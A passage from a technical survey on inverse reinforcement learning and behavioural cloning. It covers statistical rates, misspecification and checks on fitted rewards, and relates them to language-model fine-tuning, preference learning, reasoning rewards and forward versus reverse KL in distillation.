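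This calculation holds only in the limit of a long log, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version for finite logs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess KL is at most a constant times $d_{\mathrm{eff}}\log(1/\delta)/n$, plus a term that shrinks like $1/n^2$. The squared parameter error $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ falls at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for reward learning gave only a $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The theorem assumes bounded features and parameters, no flat directions in the family, and a log above a certain length. It does not assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal or visits every state.

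With the constants in the proof, the threshold for the running example is about 10,000 trajectories at 95% confidence, even though the example has only two parameters. This is a sufficient condition, so the fast rate may begin much earlier. A second version of the theorem has no threshold, but its error bound grows with the allowed size of $\theta$.

No estimator can improve on the $1/n$ rate. The proof places at least $8^d$ candidate parameters so close together that their trajectory distributions are nearly identical, and $n$ trajectories contain too little information to identify which candidate produced them. For any estimator, there is therefore some demonstrator in that neighbourhood for which the squared error is at least $c\beta d/n$ with probability at least one half. The proof's constant $c$ is about 0.00014, so the bound establishes the rate but gives little indication of the actual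 size of the error. This lower bound matches the upper bound, up to logarithms, only for deterministic transitions and a well-specified family.

### Cloning with the same log

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behavioural cloning also achieves a rate of $1/n$. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, $D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)})^2$, which is at most 2 and never larger than the KL. If a finite policy class $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator, cloning with the usual log-loss has

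$$D_H^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The counterpart for log-linear policies is the $d/n$ rate mentioned earlier.

This bound does not depend on the number of steps $T$, although the earlier worst case for cloning grew like $T^2$. That worst case fixed the average error per step, which can be small even when the error at one step is large. Log-loss adds up the errors along the trajectory, and with $n$ trajectories that total falls to about $\log|\Pi|/n$ regardless of $T$.

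If the demonstrator is deterministic, then until the learner first deviates, it is in exactly the states the demonstrator would have reached. The probability that it ever deviates is therefore the same along the learner's trajectories as along the demonstrator's, and the lost return is at most that probability times the range of returns $R$. The resulting bound on the return gap is $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, the bound is 8.5% of $R$.

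If the demonstrator acts at random, the return gap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and it is proportional to how much the random choices affect the return. Foster and colleagues prove that neither this rate nor the one for deterministic demonstrators can be improved in general, even if the learner may query the demonstrator during training. When rewards of up to 1 arrive at every step, the learner needs a number of trajectories proportional to $T$ if the demonstrator is deterministic, and can need a number proportional to $T^2$ if it is random. The learner also needs $T^2$ for a deterministic demonstrator if the policy has separate parameters for every step, because $\log|\Pi|$ then grows with $T$. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with returns rescaled to a fixed range, longer episodes did not make cloning worse.

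All these results assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator.

### Which reward each loss picks when none fits

With unlimited data, the likelihood and min-max losses both converge to the reward whose soft-optimal policy has the smallest forward KL from the demonstrator's trajectories. Statisticians call this the projection of the demonstrator onto the family. Other criteria converge to different rewards. The table is for the demonstrator who plays $a$ half the time at the first step, which no reward $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ reproduces, with $\beta=1$. As before, $p_1$, $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the probabilities of $a$ at the first step and in $x$ and $y$ at the second.

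| Criterion | Reward it selects | $p_1$ | $p_x$ | $p_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | none | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood or min-max loss | (0, 2) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Reverse KL over trajectories | (0.77, 2.67) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Any f-divergence between state visits | every reward with $\theta_x=\theta_y$ | 0.50 | any value | same as $p_x$ |
| Likelihood with ordinary optimal values | (0.61, 1.95) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

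The reverse KL gives $a$ a positive reward in $x$, even though the demonstrator chooses it there only a third of the time. The fitted policy reaches $x$ on only 16% of trajectories, so errors there add little to the loss, and a higher value for $x$ brings the first-step probability closer to 0.5. The state divergences determine only that $x$ and $y$ are equally valuable.

The model with ordinary optimal values has a second minimum at $(-0.72,1.71)$, where the loss is 1.088, compared with 1.085 at the first. Whether the demonstrator appears to like or dislike $a$ in $x$ could therefore depend on where the search starts. The soft model's linear loss is convex, which rules this out.

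More data soon stops helping. The projection has a KL of 0.133 from this demonstrator, and the min-max loss has an effective dimension of 2.67. By the formula above, the sampling error is about equal to the misspecification error after ten trajectories and about a hundredth of it after a thousand.

### What log-loss gives up

The forward-KL projection can also be a poor choice by other standards. Suppose a demonstrator plays $a$ at each of the $T$ steps of a trip, and the learner must choose between two policies. The patchy policy always plays $a$, except on the 1% of trips that start in an unusual state, where it plays $a$ with probability 0.1 at each step. The unsteady policy plays $a$ with probability 0.98 at every step of every trip.

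For $T=100$, the log-loss is $0.01\times100\times\log10=2.30$ for the patchy policy and $-100\log0.98=2.02$ for the unsteady one. The learner therefore picks the unsteady policy, which completes only 13% of trips without a deviation, compared with 99% for the patchy policy. In squared Hellinger distance, the selected policy is 1.5 times as far from the demonstrator as the patchy one for $T=1$, 10 times for $T=10$ and 64 times for $T=100$.

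Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyse this ratio, which they call the approximation factor. They prove that under log-loss it is at most a constant times $T\log W/\delta$, where $W$ is the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probability for an action to a candidate policy's (10 in the example). If some policy gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator takes, the factor can be infinite. The upper bound also covers likelihood-based reward learning, because that method minimises log-loss over the family's soft-optimal policies.

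The growth with $T$ is avoidable in principle. An existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, compares candidate policies in pairs, using a bounded function of the ratio of their probabilities for a whole trajectory. In the example with 100 steps, an ordinary trip counts 0.47 in favour of the patchy policy and an unusual one counts at most 1 against it, so the method selects the patchy policy by a wide margin. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the method's approximation factor is constant. But it requires searching over pairs of policies and multiplying probability ratios over all $T$ steps, which is impractical for large policy classes.

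Methods that need less computation face two obstacles. First, no loss that adds up separate terms for each step can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than $T$. The proof uses policies with separate parameters for every step and a best-in-class error of only $2^{-T}$, so it does not show how badly such losses perform when the misspecification is larger. Second, under the standard cryptographic assumption that recovering a hidden parity rule from noisy examples is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm for log-linear policies can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to one that grows somewhat faster than any power of $\log T$.

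Between these limits, more computation can improve accuracy somewhat. With two actions, fitting blocks of $K$ steps together reduces the factor to order $T/K$, but the running time grows exponentially with $K$. These are worst-case results and don't imply that log-loss does badly on ordinary driving or robot data.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

The loss shows when a family cannot reproduce the demonstrator, but it may not show when the assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this second problem behavioural misspecification and distinguishes it from function classes that are too small. Every policy that gives all actions positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so a perfect fit does not show that the demonstrator has the fitted reward.

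A richer reward family can hide errors in the behavioural model. Suppose a demonstrator with reward $(0,2)$ ignores the future and so plays $a$ half the time at the first step. A learner that assumes proper planning, and allows a first-step reward $\kappa$ for $a$, fits this behaviour exactly with $\kappa=-0.717$, a false penalty on $a$ that compensates for the demonstrator's lack of foresight. If the two first-step actions then swap effects, the learner predicts $a$ with probability 0.193, but the demonstrator still plays it half the time. Without $\kappa$, the family cannot fit the original behaviour, and the wrong planning assumption shows up as a higher loss.

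Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how large the resulting error in the reward can be. They measure it with a distance called STARC. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, scale what remains to length 1, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

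The first result is that nearly identical policies can come from nearly opposite rewards. In the running example, the rewards given by $\theta=(0,0.02)$ and $(0,-0.02)$ are a distance of 1 apart but produce action probabilities within 0.01 of each other. The theorem covers every behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including the soft-optimal one. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't prevent this, because a large shaping term can make up that size without affecting behaviour.

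The second result is that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, however close to the true one, then for some true reward the learned reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more. For example, suppose the demonstrator multiplies second-step rewards by 0.99, gets a bonus of 1,000 for reaching $y$ on top of the reward $(0,2)$, and gets a penalty of 495 for playing $a$ at the first step. The bonus and the penalty almost cancel, and it plays $a$ with probability 0.67. A learner that knows the bonus but assumes no discounting infers a penalty of 500. An agent with that reward and the true discount factor would play $a$ with probability 0.013.

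The same holds for errors in the assumed transition probabilities. In this example, an error of 0.01 in the chance that $b$ leads to $y$ shifts the inferred payment by 10.

Skalse and Abate's conclusion that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to misspecification holds for the worst case over all rewards, but their theorems don't show how often such cases arise. The examples above depend on an agent who is almost indifferent, or on large rewards that almost cancel. For the demonstrator with reward $(0,2)$ and no bonus, the same error in the discount factor shifts the inferred payment by only 0.007. A reward family that excludes large cancelling terms avoids much of the danger, as long as the true reward has no such terms.

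A wrong entropy weight is harmless by this measure, because it only rescales the learned reward.

One remedy is a better behavioural model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes adding detail to the model by hand or learning the model from data. For the second approach, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner with only one data set and a preference for simple explanations cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model. It also needs outside information, such as a task in which the experimenter already knows the person's goal.

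### Demonstrators of different quality

Outside information can also be a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume no particular pattern of mistakes. The learner is given a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$'s return falls short of the best possible return under the true reward, and it keeps every reward function consistent with all the bounds. Each reward function is non-negative and sums to 1 over all state-action pairs, which gives the bounds a fixed scale.

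Suppose the true rewards for a single choice between $a$ and $b$ are 0.25 and 0.75. One demonstrator always plays $a$ and has a declared bound of 0.5. Another plays $b$ 90% of the time and has a declared bound of 0.05. If the log contains equal numbers of choices from both, $a$ makes up 55% of it, so maximum likelihood with a common entropy weight gives $a$ the higher reward. Using the bounds gives a better answer. If $a$ were better than $b$ by $g$, the second demonstrator would lose $0.9g$, which can be at most 0.05, so $g$ is at most 0.056. But $b$ can be better than $a$ by up to 0.5, which is the true difference.

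Maximum likelihood can still fail when each demonstrator has its own entropy weight. Kim and colleagues construct data sets that make their own error bound as small as desired, while the error of a maximum entropy estimator with weights set from the declared bounds stays constant. An estimator that learns from rankings of the demonstrators can fail in the same way.

The simplest guarantee applies when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the optimal policy. Under every reward the learner keeps, the optimal policy then falls short of the best achievable return by at most the mixture's average declared bound plus the sum of the absolute differences between the mixture's occupancy measure and the optimal policy's. A second guarantee doesn't need a near-optimal mixture, but it requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's bound is tight enough to exclude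 it.

The method depends on the declared bounds being valid. If the declared bound for the demonstrator who always plays $a$ were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the learner would discard the true reward. Bounds may also have to be very tight to be useful. A new demonstrator is guaranteed to exclude further rewards if its bound is smaller than the share of time it spends in new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. With 50 visited pairs and 20% of the time spent in new ones, this condition requires a bound below 0.004. The constant reward satisfies every bound, so the learner also needs another rule to pick a useful reward from the set. Experiments in a grid world and in language-model fine-tuning agreed with the theory.

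### Checking a fitted reward

Held-out likelihood detects two of these problems. The first is having too few demonstrations for the family. In a well-specified family with $d$ parameters and deterministic transitions, the loss per trajectory should be about $d/n$ higher on new trajectories than on the $n$ training trajectories, or 0.01 higher in the case with 10 parameters and 1,000 trajectories. A much larger difference suggests overfitting.

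The second problem is a family that doesn't fit. The learner can detect this by comparing the reward's held-out loss with that of a flexible cloned policy. For the demonstrator in the table above, the fitted reward $(0,2)$ has a loss of 1.052, while a cloned policy with enough data reaches 0.919. The difference, 0.133, is the misspecification error. The log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.46 per trajectory, so about 100 held-out trajectories are enough to put the difference three standard errors above zero. If the clone is no better, the family may be adequate, or the clone may have had too little data.

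The feature gap helps to locate the fault. For features inside a linear family, the gap should be zero at the minimum of the min-max loss. If it is not zero, the optimiser may have stopped early, or a penalty or a limit on $\theta$ may be restricting the reward. With the likelihood loss and random transitions, however, some gap is normal on a finite log. Features outside the family are more informative. In the example, the demonstrator plays $a$ at the first step with probability 0.5, while the fitted policy plays it with probability 0.672. With 100 trajectories, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.05, so the gap is more than three standard errors. This gap is also the slope of the loss with respect to the missing parameter $\kappa$, so it directly tests whether adding $\kappa$ would help.

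Matching features guarantees performance only for rewards inside the family, so the learner should also compare returns under rewards that the family leaves out but that users might care about. Some gaps matter more than others. In the sailing experiment, for example, a few moves accounted for most of the lost return. Running the fitted policy in a simulator and scoring it on collisions, cost or discomfort can reveal such failures even when the likelihood is good.

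Sensitivity to $\beta$ is easy to test by refitting with the entropy weight halved and doubled. If the family is linear, with no penalty, limit or known non-zero reward, $\theta$ should halve or double and the policy should stay the same. If the policy changes, something in the setup fixes the scale of the reward, and $\beta$ needs to be estimated or justified. For instance, if the reward for $a$ in $y$ is already known to be 2, then $\beta=1$ predicts $a$ with probability 0.881 and $\beta=2$ predicts it with probability 0.731. Comparing these predictions with the log can show which is right.

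The discount factor and the transition probabilities should be treated the same way, since small errors in them can do more damage. A flexible family may fit the log equally well for every assumed value, so the learner should compare the refitted rewards' predictions in a changed environment, as in the transfer tests. If those predictions differ widely, the log alone is not enough to choose between them.

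## Language models: when supervised fine-tuning is already reward learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training it on a large body of text, developers often adapt it to a task by supervised fine-tuning. They collect demonstrated responses and raise the probability that the model gives to each token in them. This is behavioural cloning, and it is also a form of reward learning because text is an unusually simple environment.

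### Appending a token leaves nothing to chance

The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. This transition is deterministic, so the corrections $\delta_t$ that separate the likelihood loss from the min-max loss are zero for $t \geq 1$. The remaining correction, $\delta_0$, comes from the choice of prompt. It is also zero if the learner averages $J^*$ over the recorded prompts, as happens when a training method generates its responses to the prompts in the log. The two losses then agree on any finite set of demonstrations and for any reward family.

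This holds only when the model writes everything after the prompt. If it runs a web search or talks to a user, some of the text comes from elsewhere, so the transitions are random again and the losses can differ on a finite log.

Each state also has exactly one history, because the text so far is the history. A reward for a whole response can therefore sit on its last token. For a total reward $R(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the soft Bellman equations give

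$$\pi(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-V(x)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad V(x)=\beta\log\sum_{y'}\exp\big(R(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

Taking logarithms shows that $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the sum of the log-policy rewards of the tokens, equals $R(x,y)-V(x)$. This sum ranks the responses to one prompt in the same order as $R$, but we can't use it to compare responses to different prompts, because $V(x)$ is unknown.

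The general theorem on log-policy rewards implies that supervised fine-tuning is min-max reward learning in which the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities the network can represent. A developer who has fine-tuned a model therefore already has the fitted reward, which is the model's log-probabilities. The main objection to log-policy rewards, that they fail when the dynamics change, matters little for plain text, because appending a token always has the same effect.

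*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same equivalence through IQ-Learn, whose objective reduces to the fine-tuning loss if it has no penalty on the reward. The paper also proves that the error in the learned reward is at most the error in the policy's occupancy measure divided by $\mu$, which measures how strongly convex the penalty is. But the equivalence holds only without a penalty, so $\mu$ is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error in rewards read off a fine-tuned model.

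Such a reward has no obvious use. The fine-tuned policy $\hat\pi$ is already soft-optimal for $\beta\log\hat\pi$, so training on that reward with the usual entropy bonus just returns $\hat\pi$. Without the bonus, the best policy always outputs the most probable response, which favours short responses because every extra token lowers the total reward.

Li and colleagues correct for length by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token then earns a high reward if the second half of training made it more likely. They used 100,000 demonstrations and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and asked GPT-4o to compare the new policies with the fine-tuned ones on three benchmarks. The new policies had win rates of 55–67%, compared with 40–51% without the subtraction. The improvement is consistent, but this reward is not the one in the equivalence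 theorem. The result may mean only that pushing the model further in the direction of fine-tuning helps.

### When a reward model adds nothing

Many developers fit a separate reward model and then train the policy on it by reinforcement learning, which takes more steps than fine-tuning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask what the extra steps can add if the aim is to maximise likelihood.

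Their first two theorems concern preference data, which consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt with a label for the one people preferred. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ as

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The two-stage method fits $R$ to the labels by maximum likelihood and then finds the soft-optimal policy for $R$, whereas the direct method substitutes $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for $R$ and fits the policy itself.

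Suppose the reward class is exactly the set of log-probabilities of policies in the policy class. Both routes minimise the same loss over the same functions, so the fitted reward is $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly fitted policy. Reinforcement learning with $\beta=1$ returns $\hat\pi$, as it did for the fine-tuned policy. The second theorem adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The two-stage route then gives the same policy as direct preference optimisation (DPO), provided the policy class contains the best of all possible policies both with and without the reference. Both theorems hold for any amount of data, but they assume exact optimisation.

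The first result also holds for demonstrations. Min-max learning over log-policy rewards selects the log of the cloned policy as the reward, and reinforcement learning with that reward returns the cloned policy. Swamy and colleagues mention this extension but don't work it out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence theorem provides the missing step.

The third theorem is about demonstrations from the start. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the model learns to prefer each demonstrated response to one it has written itself. In a linear version, the update raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's own sample. The second part has no effect on average, since

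$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The expected gradient is therefore that of supervised fine-tuning, whatever the policy class, and the samples contribute only noise.

The original SPIN differs in that it uses a logistic loss and takes its samples from the model as it stood at the start of each round. At the start of a round, every pair has weight one half, so the expected gradient is half the fine-tuning gradient. Later in the round, pairs that the model already separates well get less weight, and the equivalence no longer holds. The theorem is therefore compatible with the tests by Li and colleagues, in which SPIN beat the fine-tuned model in all twelve comparisons, with win rates of 51–59%.

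### The summarisation puzzle

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two-stage route adds anything in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 prompts with human preferences. Both routes started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used DPO as the optimiser. The direct route trained the policy on the human preference pairs. The two-stage route trained a reward model on those pairs, used it to rank 25 new summaries per post, and trained the policy on the best and worst of them. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, with three training runs per method.

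The two-stage route had a win rate 10–12 points higher than the direct method, and the gap stayed roughly the same with smaller fractions of the data. Adding a round of two-stage training on top of the direct method also improved the regularised likelihood, so the judge's preferences can't fully explain the gap.

They considered several reasons:

- The policy's own samples might be valuable in themselves. But the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the original pairs, so they contain no new information about human preferences.
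- The direct route might stay less close to the reference policy. Both routes used the same regulariser, though, and the gap remained.
- Extra samples might make optimisation easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. The two-stage route still helped when all the training pairs came from one policy.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining.

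They favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A toy case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a demonstrator writes two digits and gets a reward of 5 if they add up to 12, with $\beta=1$. The reward needs one parameter, the value of a correct total. The policy needs more, because its choice of first digit has to allow for the second. It starts with 0, 1 or 2 with probability 0.009 each, because no second digit can then bring the total to 12, and with each larger digit with probability 0.139. The right second digit depends on the first, so a table of the policy has 99 free probabilities. In a long log, cloning that table takes about 99 times as many demonstrations as fitting the one-parameter reward.

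In the summarisation experiments, however, the reward model and the policy were nearly the same network, so neither class was smaller. The hypothesis therefore also requires that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. The reward model then finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. A fourth theorem shows that the two-stage route gives the maximum-likelihood policy within this narrower set if the policy class can represent the soft-optimal policy exactly and that policy's log-probabilities count as a simple reward.

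Two results support the idea. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the policy's size. The two-stage route also had little or no advantage in two tasks where checking should be no easier than writing. Its advantage was about 1 point with two-word summaries and zero with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary.

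The results on both tasks have other explanations. When summaries are only two words long, one has little room to be better than another. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model doesn't see the reference summary for a new post, so it can't predict the score well, and a poor reward model would fail to help under almost any hypothesis. Nobody measured the complexity of the rewards and policies directly. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close with enough data, but the gap showed no sign of closing. Swamy and colleagues reply that the data set was far too small. They claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others, which seems fair. The experiments used preferences, so they are indirect evidence about demonstrations.

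Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that training on constantly refreshed samples and on occasionally refreshed ones worked about equally well on mathematics and instruction following. Both strongly outperformed training on a fixed data set, so the advantage doesn't require fresh samples at every step.

### Learning explicit rewards from demonstrations

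The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that demonstrations are attractive because preference labels are noisy and expensive. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also cites the classical result that cloning errors can grow with the square of the horizon. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this result applies to text, since a model that can only append tokens can't undo a mistake. But a model that reasons before answering can write that its last step was wrong and try again, so the ability to recover may matter there.

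Reasoning also breaks the equivalence between fine-tuning and reward learning in a more basic way, because demonstrations often contain only the final answer $a$ to a question $q$, while the model writes a chain of reasoning $z$ first. The likelihood of the answer is then $\sum_z\pi(a,z\mid q)$, which has far too many terms to compute. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids computing this sum by learning a reward on answers. With a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the optimal policy gives $a$ a total probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$. The likelihood gradient is again the average reward gradient on the demonstrator's answers minus the average on the policy's answers, and both averages can be estimated from samples.

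Their practical method, RARO, departs from this derivation. A critic compares a demonstrated answer with one from the policy and must either pick which is the demonstrated one or declare a tie. The policy receives a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the demonstrated one. The table shows accuracy on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems. For poetry, it shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

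| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here because it trains the model to answer without reasoning. It slightly lowered the larger model's DeepMath score, which was 44.2% before any training. A stronger baseline rewards chains of reasoning that make the demonstrated answer more probable, which approximates the likelihood more directly. It reached 49.3% on DeepMath with the larger model, but only 2.2% on Countdown.

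The DeepMath result fits poorly with the hypothesis about simple rewards, because Cai and colleagues describe checking these answers as about as hard as solving the problems. But their critic can compare two answers, which is easier than checking one alone. Removing the comparison lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 41.3% to 36.9%.

Other work trains the discriminator on complete responses. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a discriminator learns to score a teacher model's responses above the student's, and the student then trains on that score. The method needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), notes that the score favours whatever distinguishes the teacher's responses from the student's. As with GAIL, such a reward reflects a difference between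 two policies, so it becomes less informative as the student improves.

When demonstrations do include the reasoning, a reward can score individual steps. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with three models on three benchmarks. A reward only at the last token beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. The three gains on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, were 14–16 points. The other four gains were under 2 points, within the error bars. Rewarding every token was less stable, and one model's GSM8K accuracy was 38.4%, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

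The method is presented as needing no answer checker, but its critic rates the policy's reasoning as good when the final answer matches the demonstrator's. On GSM8K, the demonstrated answers are generally correct, so matching them amounts to checking against an answer key. The large gains on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence that the method infers a reward from the reasoning itself.

However, the learned reward can also help select answers and locate errors. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts was better than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. When Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in one model's reward fell within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning on its own has no step that trains a model to judge bad reasoning.

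### Forward and reverse KL on the model's own text

If the demonstrator is a language model, it can give its full next-token probabilities at any point in any text. Training a student model to match this teacher's probabilities is called distillation. The developer can choose separately whether the text comes from the teacher or the student, and whether to minimise forward or reverse KL at each token. Forward KL on the teacher's text has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning, and forward KL on the student's text is DAgger. Reverse KL on the student's text adds up to the reverse KL over whole responses, although most implementations ignore how updating the student changes the text it writes.

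In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) independently varied the direction of the KL divergence and whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, at two learning rates and with three runs each. Forward KL reached an average accuracy of 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The best result was 72% on the student's own text and 73% on the teacher's.

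The gradients suggest why reverse KL is more fragile. With student probabilities $\pi_S$ and teacher probabilities $\pi_T$, the derivatives with respect to the student's score for token $v$ are

$$\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)\quad\text{and}\quad\pi_S(v)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)\Big]$$

for forward and reverse KL respectively. Suppose there are two tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.01. Forward KL pushes its score up with strength 0.89, and reverse KL with strength 0.067. Under reverse KL, the student is slow to learn about tokens it almost never picks. Such tokens are likely to be more common in text that the teacher wrote, which would fit the finding that reverse KL works better on the student's own text.

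These results are evidence against any general advantage of training on a model's own samples. They also fit the hypothesis about simple rewards, because distillation has no separate, simpler reward to learn. Training on the student's own samples did help with harder versions of Countdown under both KLs, but the benefit didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

The choice between forward and reverse KL also affects how varied the student's text is. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that once forward-KL training has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining KL. This is the same equality between entropy and loss that held for linear rewards in the maximum entropy problem. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy. Zucchet and Linderman attribute the low entropy of models distilled on their own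 text to reverse KL rather than to the source of the text.

Experimental results conflict on which KL gives better answers when training on the student's own text. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), forward KL had higher scores on science questions at most checkpoints, and higher entropy at all of them. The comparison also changed the KL estimator, using the most probable tokens for forward KL and sampled tokens for reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman found the opposite on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where reverse KL slightly improved the student and forward KL made it worse. They caution that they sampled answers at temperature 1, directly from the model's probabilities. This puts a high-entropy student at a disadvantage because it picks unlikely tokens more often, and a lower temperature could narrow the gap.
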